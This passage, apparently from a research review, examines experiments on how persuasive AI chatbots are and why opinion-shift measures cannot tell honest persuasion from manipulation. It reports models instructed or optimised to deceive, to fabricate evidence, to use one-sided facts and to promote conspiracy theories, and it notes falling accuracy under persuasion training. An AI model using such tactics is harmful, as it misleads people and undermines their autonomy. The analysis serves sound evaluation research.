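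However, the twelve comparisons varied far more than chance would explain, and the studies measured different things. Some recorded agreement on a five-point scale, some recorded support for a policy on a 101-point scale, and some asked what people intended to do. One team counted how often people taking a quiz went along with the persuader. Another asked people how effective a message seemed, but people can rate a message as effective without changing their own views. The model, the topic and whether there was a conversation together explained most of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that twelve data points are too few for so many factors. Their search also ended in May 2025, so the average includes GPT-3 and nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it a poor guide to current systems.

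### Debate champions, canvassers and real donations

Newer models have out-persuaded much stronger human opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg.

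The human persuaders were unusually good. One group was the top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The top prize for most groups was £1,000. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

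| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to it, and the improvement from coaching was small enough to be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

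In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to the AI, a canvasser or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

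This is strong evidence that current models can out-persuade skilled people in text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants were paid volunteers, that a £1 donation is a small decision, and that experienced salespeople, politicians or trusted friends might do better.

### Why the size of a shift does not identify its cause

The results so far do not say whether the persuaders reasoned with people or manipulated them. Hölbling and colleagues found that researchers had almost exclusively reported outcomes, without measuring the psychological processes behind them, and point out that different processes can produce similar outcomes. This follows from how researchers calculate the effect:

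1. For a given control group, the average treatment effect depends only on the distribution of final scores in the persuaded group, meaning how many people end up at each point on the scale. In fact it depends only on the average of that distribution.
2. The persuader's method enters the calculation only through those final scores.
3. So two methods that lead to the same distribution of final scores have the same effect, and the effect cannot tell a researcher which method the persuader used.

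For example, suppose two chatbots argue for a 20 mph speed limit in towns. Model A correctly reports the results of real trials. Model B invents a trial in which road deaths fell by half. Each model talks to a different group of four people. In both groups, the starting scores are 30, 45, 55 and 70, which average 50, and the final scores are 38, 58, 66 and 78, which average 60. A control group stays at 50. The effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points for both models.

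Model B planted a false belief, so on the trickery account it manipulated people and model A did not. But the two groups' scores are identical, person by person, so no statistic calculated from them can show which model lied. Averages and odds ratios are the same for both groups, and so is the number of flips, because one person in each group crosses the midpoint, from 45 to 58. A larger sample would only make the estimates of the two 10-point effects more precise.

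Sound evidence and invented statistics surely don't have exactly equal effects in real life, and if researchers knew how the effects differed, the size of a shift could be a clue to whether a model was honest. Suppose 60% of experiments with dishonest models produced shifts of at least 10 points, and only 30% of experiments with honest models did. A shift of that size would then double the odds that the model was dishonest. If the two percentages were the same, the shift would not change the odds.

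The best available evidence suggests that they may be close. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them. Across thirteen groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, but they give no reason to expect that a researcher could recognise model B by the size of its effect.

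Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for the finding about the number of claims, which their data cannot separate. Each extra claim might add a little persuasion, more claims might raise the chance of mentioning the one that matters to a particular person, or people might treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two could be ordinary rational persuasion, provided the claims are true and relevant. The third is a mental shortcut, and a persuader who padded out a weak case to exploit it would be manipulating people under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Any of the three could produce a lead of several points over debate champions.

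Some evaluators don't separate opinion change from manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, that a "significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation". Their definition treats unfair or non-transparent influence as an especially important case, but their main scores record only how far opinions moved and how often they moved in the intended direction. Models A and B would therefore receive the same manipulation scores. A developer who used such a score to make a model less manipulative might instead make it worse at explaining true things.

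### Why behaviour and persistence don't settle it

Measuring people's actions as well as their opinions does not distinguish the two models, because people can act on a false belief as readily as on a true one. If equal numbers of people in the two groups sign a petition for the 20 mph limit after the conversations, the researcher learns that both models changed behaviour but not which one invented a trial.

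The donation experiment has this difficulty. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging donations. Some of these, such as information about what a donation achieves, sound like reasons. Others sound more like pressure, such as anticipated regret (getting people to imagine feeling bad if they don't give) and commitment escalation (moving from a small agreement to a larger one). The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14 items, though one might expect it to score higher only on information if it had worked mainly by informing people. The largest gap was on planning when and how to act, followed by commitment escalation. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have given high ratings on every item. The ratings therefore can't establish whether the model used pressure.

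Persistence is a more interesting test because a psychological theory links it to reasoning. The Elaboration Likelihood Model distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. Opinions that people have thought through tend to last longer, so a lasting change perhaps came from reasoning.

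In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects on donations were also undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had wondered whether long, rapid messages left people too little time to argue back. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one, but it kept at least as large a share of its original size, about a seventh. This is modest evidence against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed people.

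A lasting change in opinion is not evidence that the AI was honest. A person can think hard about model B's invented trial, connect it with her own experience of dangerous roads and remember it for a year. She would have taken the central route to persuasion, but from a false premise. If both groups in the example had returned to an average of 52 ten months later, the models would still be tied. A quick fade is not evidence of manipulation either, since people also forget sound evidence.

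### When the influence fails

A model can also lie without moving opinions. Suppose a third chatbot, model C, tells the same lie as model B, but its participants find it implausible and their average stays at 50. The researchers would find no effect, and a company might take this as proof that the model is safe, although it lied to everyone it spoke to. If manipulation requires success, model C only attempted it, but under the idea of process harm, the attempt may still wrong people.

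Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, argue that whether an influence works is a separate question from whether it is acceptable. They were writing about targeted advertising, recommender systems and digital nudges (design choices that steer people without forbidding anything). They think some highly effective influences may be acceptable, while others do harm even when they fail. For example, collecting personal data for an advertisement can violate someone's privacy whether or not the advertisement sells anything. Following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, they add that completely ineffective advertising can still irritate people, make them spend time on ad blockers and leave them distrustful of sellers.

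In the GPT-4 debates, human opponents who received personal facts about a participant were no more persuasive than those who did not. The participants had agreed to take part in research, so nobody wronged them. But if a political campaign bought the same facts without people's knowledge, those people could still object to the campaign's use of their information on privacy grounds, even if it persuaded no one.

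Susser and Grimaldi want researchers to start from the ethical concern and then choose what to measure. To study autonomy, they suggest asking whether people know that something is trying to influence them and for what purpose, and whether they feel used once someone explains the influence to them. These questions don't measure how well the influence worked.

A null result may also be weak evidence about effectiveness itself. For ordinary GPT-4, the estimate was 22% higher odds than for a human opponent, with an interval from −16% to +77%, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 being slightly less persuasive than a person or much more persuasive.

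### What opinion shift is good for

Opinion shift still has some use as a measure. Its defenders can say that it allows comparison between studies and answers the question of scale, and both claims hold up fairly well. They can also say that it puts an upper limit on the harm changed opinions could be doing, but that claim needs heavy qualification.

Results are easy to compare when researchers keep the design fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues could rank debaters, canvassers and AI models because all of them were tested on the same issues, with the same scale and the same kind of control group. Comparing results across research teams is much harder because the outcomes differ, as they do in the meta-analysis. Converting the results to Hedges' *g* gives them a common unit, but a rating of how effective a message seems still doesn't measure opinion change.

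Governments and others worried about elections can reasonably care how much a persuader changes opinion, whatever its method and even if all its claims are true. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. But these results apply to people who had the conversation, and few voters will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them. If 2% of an electorate did so and moved by an average of 14 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 points. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise expect that the number of people a persuader reaches may matter more than its skill.

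The third claim, that changed opinions can hardly have hurt anyone if opinions hardly moved, is false for averages. Suppose a chatbot moves 50 people up by 20 points and another 50 down by 20 points. The average effect is zero, yet everyone's opinion has changed a lot. Something like this could well happen in practice, because attempts at persuasion sometimes backfire. A small average can also include large changes in a few people. If 95 people do not move at all and five move 40 points, the average effect is 2 points. Most readers would dismiss that as tiny, but those five might be the people with an eating disorder or a gambling problem.

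The claim partly holds if we assume that the persuader never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Then, by Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, the share of people who moved by at least *d* points is at most the average effect divided by *d*. With an average effect of 2 points, at most 2/40, or 5%, can have moved by 40 points or more. For a chatbot with a million users, that limit still allows 50,000 people to have moved that far. Without the assumption there is no such limit, and researchers cannot confirm the assumption for each individual, because they cannot see what that person would have answered without the conversation.

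Researchers can check whether an average effect holds across subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, into 49 subgroups. The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the subgroups and was statistically significant in 45 of them, so it is unlikely that one large subgroup produced the whole result. The lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the position, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move. The analysis could still miss vulnerable people, who may be rare in a panel of paid volunteers and need not share any characteristic that the researchers recorded. Publishing the full spread of individual changes in the persuaded and control groups alongside the averages would help. If many more people moved sharply in either direction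 after talking to the chatbot than after the control task, a small average change would look less harmless.

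## Experiments that change how the model argues

An average effect reflects everything the persuader did, even when researchers calculate it separately for small groups of participants. To find out which part of a conversation changed people's opinions, researchers can vary how the model argues. They write several instructions for the same model, for example to give evidence, to tell stories or to avoid facts altogether. They then randomly assign each participant to one version and compare the shifts in opinion. This is easy with an LLM because a few new sentences change its method, whereas a human canvasser would need retraining and might slip back into old habits.

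In an early experiment in 2024, Anthropic compared several prompts for persuasive writing, one of which called for deception. Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in one condition and gave it only a goal in another. Larger experiments since 2024 suggest that models persuade people mostly by supplying facts, or at least statements that look like facts. Concluding from this that the persuasion was rational requires several further inferences, some of which are unsound.

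### What random assignment identifies

Suppose a chatbot argues for a new tram line. A researcher tells one version to use facts and another to avoid them, then randomly assigns participants to a version. Compared with a control group, the first version shifts opinions by 10 points and the second by 4. Because the assignment was random, the 6-point difference estimates the average effect of telling the chatbot to use facts rather than avoid them.

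But an instruction usually changes more than the thing it names. The version with facts may also write longer messages, sound more confident and answer objections that the other version leaves unanswered, and these differences would contribute to the 6 points too. If the extra length added 2 points and the answers to objections added 1, the facts would account for only 3. The experiment can't show how much each feature contributed, because the researcher randomised the instruction and not the length, the tone or the number of facts.

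The model also has to follow the instruction it was given. If following it perfectly would produce a 6-point difference, but the "no facts" version cites figures in half of its conversations anyway, the difference will shrink to about 3 points. If the model ignored the instruction completely, there would be no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that facts don't matter. Researchers therefore need to check what the model wrote, by reading the conversations or by having human coders or an LLM judge label them. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, where "manipulation" means only the thing the experimenter changed.

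If the check finds that the model disobeyed, she should keep every participant and report how often it obeyed. Participants who ask for sources are more likely to get them, so discarding the conversations where the model disobeyed would mostly remove curious and sceptical people, and the two groups would no longer differ only by chance.

### How much one word in a prompt can change

*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) examined how such instructions affect the text itself. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral wrote arguments on controversial subjects such as the death penalty and climate change. Two of the prompts were identical except that one asked for "rational arguments" and the other for "emotional arguments". The researchers used a program to measure the share of words in various psychological categories, and did not test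 the arguments on people.

The emotional prompt produced more emotional words, but its output also scored higher on nearly every category that the researchers had chosen as a sign of *rational* persuasion, including words that express insight and certainty. The main exception was words about causes. Angry language was more common under the rational prompt. The researchers take this to mean that emotional prompts can still generate complex rational arguments, but a word count is weak evidence for that, because a sentence like "I know this is hard for you" could score as insight without giving a reason for anything.

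Four judges also read 517 of the responses and looked for six influence techniques popularized by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Under the rational prompt, most models relied on authority (what experts and institutions say) and social proof (what many other people think or do). Under the emotional prompt, they used social proof even more, along with appeals to liking and to consistency with earlier commitments. An appeal to authority can be good evidence, or it can discourage someone from thinking the matter through, so an experimenter who called the first condition "rational persuasion" would be relying on the wording of her prompt. She might also have no emotional condition at all, since the researchers report that there were no emotional responses from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for the judges to annotate.

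### Eight strategies and 466,769 claims

The largest experiments on strategy came from a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured opinion shift on the usual 0-to-100 scale, relative to a control group.

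The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others were:

- information, which emphasised facts and evidence;
- storytelling;
- norms, which pointed to what other people, especially similar or important ones, believe;
- moral reframing, which tied the issue to the participant's own values;
- deep canvassing, which drew out the participant's views before arguing;
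- debate, which used techniques from speeches in the UK Parliament;
- a combined prompt, which described all of these and let the model choose.

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than it. This is some evidence against the fear that AI persuades mainly through psychological technique. It isn't conclusive, because participants could leave after two exchanges, and a model that spends both asking questions has hardly begun to argue.

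Giving the model personal information about participants also made little difference. The researchers tried three ways of doing this, including one in which the model knew the participant's age, ideology and trust in AI, and the average gain was 0.4 points.

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify all the checkable claims in the conversations, 466,769 in total. On average, prompts that led to more claims produced larger shifts in opinion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. The count also serves as a check that the model followed the information prompt, but it can't show whether the model told stories when given the storytelling prompt.

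The researchers assigned prompts at random, but not claims. The figure of 0.3 points per claim is therefore the effect of a claim only if the prompts changed opinions solely through the number of claims, which is very unlikely to be exactly true. Suppose that prompt A leads to 5 claims and a shift of 8 points, while prompt B leads to 15 claims and a shift of 11. The slope is (11 − 8)/(15 − 5) = 0.3 points per claim. If prompt B also makes the model sound more confident, and the confidence adds 2 points to the shift, then each claim adds only (3 − 2)/10 = 0.1 points.

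Later evidence makes it more plausible that AI's persuasive advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Participants then gave it lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, while their ratings of qualities such as empathy and enjoyment held up. However, the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so their effects can't be separated, and participants' feeling that they had learned something doesn't show that what they learned was true.

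### Whether the falsehoods did the persuading

A claim that someone can check may well be false. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this standard, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models used the most persuasive prompt:

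| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The change for GPT-4o was larger than the percentages suggest, because the number of claims also rose. If we assume 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and 10 with the others, participants received about 16 accurate and 9 or 10 inaccurate claims with the information prompt, compared with about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate with the others. The experiment measured the combined effect of the additional accurate and inaccurate claims.

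Training for persuasion had a similar result. The team built a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. For two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The procedure is close to what Michael Klenk means by carelessness, because it selected replies only by their predicted effect.

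The inaccuracy might have caused the extra persuasion, or it might have been a by-product of a model running out of facts it knows when it tries to produce 25. To test this, the researchers told one version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to use fabricated information. That version was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. Its estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

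The researchers treat this as some evidence for the by-product explanation. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even at 20 claims per conversation, that is one extra inaccurate claim every two conversations. The model either largely ignored the instruction or was already making up a good deal under the ordinary one. Either way, the comparison provides very little evidence about how persuasive a determined liar would be.

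Two other results are more informative. When the team trained the two open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion did not detectably change, so a model can become more accurate without losing influence. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert correctly said that inaccuracy tended to rise with persuasive power, but nobody has shown that inaccurate information persuades better. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* goes too far in the other direction by stating that AIs are "equally persuasive" whether they tell the truth or lie. Showing this would require an experiment in which the model clearly lied to one group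 and clearly didn't lie to another.

The automated accuracy ratings are moderately trustworthy. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated well with the automated ones (0.84). However, all of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the largest drops in accuracy happened in other models.

### Forbidding the model to use facts

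Researchers can also test how much facts matter by removing them from the model's arguments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models talk to voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They told the model to argue for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The main comparison was between people whose AI supported opposite candidates, so the gap between them includes movement in both directions. It was about 3 points in the US and about 10 in Canada and Poland.

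In Canada and Poland, the researchers also randomly assigned some participants to a model they had told not to use facts. Among 1,530 Canadians, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2, and among 2,118 Poles it fell from 9.9 to 2.2. The table shows how far people moved from their own starting point towards the candidate the AI supported.

| Candidate the AI supported | Points moved, ordinary prompt | Points moved, no facts |
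|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.55 | 2.01 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.24 | 1.90 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.17 | 0.40 |

In the pro-Nawrocki condition, the model without facts even lowered support for Nawrocki among people who already supported him, by 3.3 points. The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with the ordinary pro-Poilievre model and by 2.5 points after a conversation with the model without facts. In Poland, the researchers found no reliable difference between prompts in how people intended to vote in the first round.

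The large drop in persuasion is good evidence that something in the forbidden material mattered, but the researchers had forbidden much more than facts. The ordinary prompt told the model to be fact-based, make compelling arguments and answer objections thoughtfully. The other prompt omitted these instructions and banned rationality, critical thinking, counterevidence and any strategy based on reasons. It also told the model that it was part of a research study on persuasion without facts.

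Lin and colleagues checked whether the model followed its instructions by having two LLMs read the conversations and code how much it used each strategy on a long list. The model used less evidence in the "no facts" condition, as intended, but it also asked fewer questions that invited reflection and did less to answer objections in advance. A more accurate name for the condition would be "no facts, no arguments and few rebuttals", and the drop of 6 to 8 points reflects all of these changes together.

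The Polish experiment helps to rule out the possibility that any change to the ordinary prompt makes the model less persuasive. The gap fell by 1.8 points in a condition where the researchers removed most of the advice on style and strategy, and by 1.6 points in another where they told the model not to adapt its messages to the participant. Neither drop was distinguishable from zero.

When barred from using facts, the model also produced some odd text. In one Canadian conversation, it compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener, before praising his "proven track record", which is a factual claim of a sort but too vague to check. Banning facts did not make the model more accurate. An automated fact-checker gave the Canadian messages an average score of about 81 out of 100 with the ordinary prompt and 76 with the ban.

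The shift that remained when the model argued without facts, about two-fifths of the original gap in Canada and a fifth in Poland, was not necessarily manipulation. A metaphor about a garden may be innocent, and campaign speeches are full of such metaphors.

### The same instruction on different sides

In the US experiment, the AI that argued for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy, on a 100-point scale, than the AI that argued for Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues had twelve other models write opening messages for the same participants and found the same imbalance in all of them. An AI system from the company Perplexity had done the fact-checking. To test it for political bias, the researchers showed 80 of its ratings to about 800 Democrats and Republicans in nearly equal numbers, and the average person agreed with every rating.

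The researchers had told both versions to take a fact-based approach. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in a Nature Asia (2025) press summary, warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". An instruction to use facts may therefore produce something close to rational persuasion on one side of a question and a good deal of misinformation on the other. Averaging over many issues and positions will hide this difference unless researchers report accuracy separately for each side.

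### Conversations with conspiracy believers

The argument that facts persuade rationally seems strongest when the facts are true and the starting belief is false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

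This surprised many people, because an influential theory holds that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs. As Costello and colleagues describe it, believers want to believe and selectively ignore evidence against their view, so facts should have almost no chance of changing their minds. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts at correction had been too general. Believers often hold unusual versions of a theory, with their own supporting details, and few human opponents know enough to answer them. Jones and Bergen note that Costello's team partly attributed the model's success to its familiarity with these obscure versions and the counterarguments to them. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided it relates to what the person believes.

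The 2024 experiment could not establish this because it combined the evidence, the friendly framing and the AI messenger, so the team ran follow-up experiments to separate them. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4, each with some feature changed. Most versions still reduced belief, and the researchers attributed the effect to the facts. With only about 160 people per version, though, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between them. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the conversations in another experiment worked whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI, which counts against the idea that people changed their minds out of deference to a machine.

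These experiments make it quite likely that believers responded to what the model told them. That is compatible with rational persuasion, and I would be a little surprised if it were mostly something else here. But a person who gives up a conspiracy theory because of tailored evidence and one who adopts a theory because of tailored falsehoods may both be believing a well-informed stranger. Costello, Pennycook and Rand accept that the technology could also persuade people into conspiracy theories, and other researchers have since tried to do this.

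### From "facts did the work" to "the persuasion was rational"

Models persuade more when they use facts, but these experiments do not by themselves show that the persuasion is rational. The instructions bundled facts with other changes, so the extra persuasion may have come partly from length or from answers to objections. Influence through facts can give people reasons that they can examine and reject, but it is not rational persuasion when the "facts" are false, and it may not be even when they are all true.

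Suppose that ten equally good studies have tested whether closing streets to cars helps local shops. Five find a benefit, and each of these should double the odds that closures help. The other five find harm, and each should halve the odds. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all ten will still be at even odds, because 2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1. Now suppose a chatbot tells her only about the five favourable studies. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds become 32 to 1, and she is 97% sure that closures help, even though the chatbot's statements were true and she reasoned correctly from them.

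She could protect herself if she knew how the chatbot was choosing its facts. If it would have found five favourable studies whether or not closures help, she learns almost nothing from them and should stay near even odds. So whether selective facts mislead people depends largely on what they know about the speaker. We accept one-sided selection from a defence lawyer because everyone knows the role and the court hears the other side, but a surgeon who listed only the benefits of an operation would wrong the patient, even if everything on the list were true.

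Chatbot users can be in either position. According to Nature Asia, participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they were closer to the court. People who ask an assistant for advice at home are closer to the patient. On the trickery account, the patient is a victim because she ends up with a false belief about the evidence as a whole. On the covert account, it depends on whether she could easily have found out that the chatbot was selecting evidence.

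Checking the accuracy of each claim can't detect selective use of evidence, because it doesn't cover what the model left out. Automated fact-checkers sometimes flag one-sidedness, but they score it inconsistently. In the US voter experiment, a paragraph against a tax on unrealised capital gains scored 95 out of 100, although the fact-checker's explanation described it as biased and focused on the drawbacks. A paragraph in favour of Trump's education policy scored 20, partly because it was one-sided. The scores therefore mix accuracy with balance, and the weight given to each varies between paragraphs.

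A better test would add a condition in which the model gives the same favourable facts along with the strongest facts on the other side. If the shift fell from 10 points to 3, around 7 points would have depended on leaving those opposing facts out. The researcher would need to keep the length similar, for the reasons above. None of the eight prompts in the 2025 UK experiments or the four in Poland created such a condition, so nobody can say how much of their effect came from one-sidedness.

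The number of facts raises a separate problem. If GPT-4o's 25 claims came in a conversation of average length, nine minutes, the participant met a new claim about every 22 seconds while also reading and typing replies. In theory she could have examined and rejected each one, as rational persuasion requires, but she almost certainly took most of them on trust. Taking claims on trust can be reasonable, as it is with doctors and encyclopaedias, but only if the source is reliable. Under the information prompt, 38% of this model's claims were inaccurate.

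She may also have taken the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Researchers could test for this by keeping the number and accuracy of the claims fixed and varying their relevance. One version of the model might give 20 true facts that bear on the policy, and another might give 20 true facts that merely mention it. If both changed people's opinions by about the same amount, most of the effect would come from the length of the list, and it would be hard to call the change rational even though the facts were accurate.

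## Experiments that compare people's final views with a standard

People can form a mistaken view from true facts, or a correct one from a bad argument. Some researchers therefore choose a standard in advance, such as the right answer to a quiz question, and measure whether a conversation moves people towards or away from it.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

The truth is the simplest standard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone. Others exchanged messages with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers,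 and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the correct answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, arguing for the correct answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
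| Claude, arguing for the incorrect answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, arguing for the incorrect answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones. People who get 70% right on their own can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70, so the last column doesn't show that Claude was better at misleading people than at informing them. Claude removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made (12.2/29.8) and about 22% of the correct answers (15.1/70.2). In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for correct answers and fell by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones, and the same calculation gives 34% and 23%. Relative to the largest possible change, both models did better when they argued for the truth.

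Quiz takers also became harder to mislead. The rate at which they followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the rate at which they followed it to a right answer did not clearly change. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people treated Claude's advice as evidence from a source whose reliability they were still judging, which is a rational way to respond even to a dishonest persuader.

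Liu and colleagues call the two directions "truthful" and "deceptive" persuasion. The labels describe the answer the persuader had to argue for, not the persuader's methods. A persuader arguing that Canberra is the capital of Australia might explain why the country built a new city or falsely claim to have grown up next to its parliament, and both would count as truthful persuasion. The deceptive label is better justified, since anyone who argues for an answer after learning that it is wrong is trying to create a false belief. The evidence of that intent is the instruction the persuader received, because the quiz scores measure only how well the attempt worked.

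### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that an LLM could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether the same method could also strengthen belief. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people whose belief in it was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A model then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers allowed it to make up evidence in every experiment except the one with an accuracy instruction.

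| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, these models changed belief by similar amounts whether they argued for or against the theory, and the safeguards on the ordinary GPT-4o made little difference. In the first experiment, though, large changes were more often toward the truth. The model moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. GPT-5.2, another model in the fourth experiment, mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

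The researchers could count a rise in belief as a move away from the truth only if they knew the theories were false. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of them as false and 2% as true. This check is good enough for the claim that the Moon landings were faked. But one recurring topic was the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and it is much less clear that someone who becomes more sceptical of it has learned something. Jones and Bergen warn that researchers' judgments of what is true are always provisional and probably reflect their own biases.

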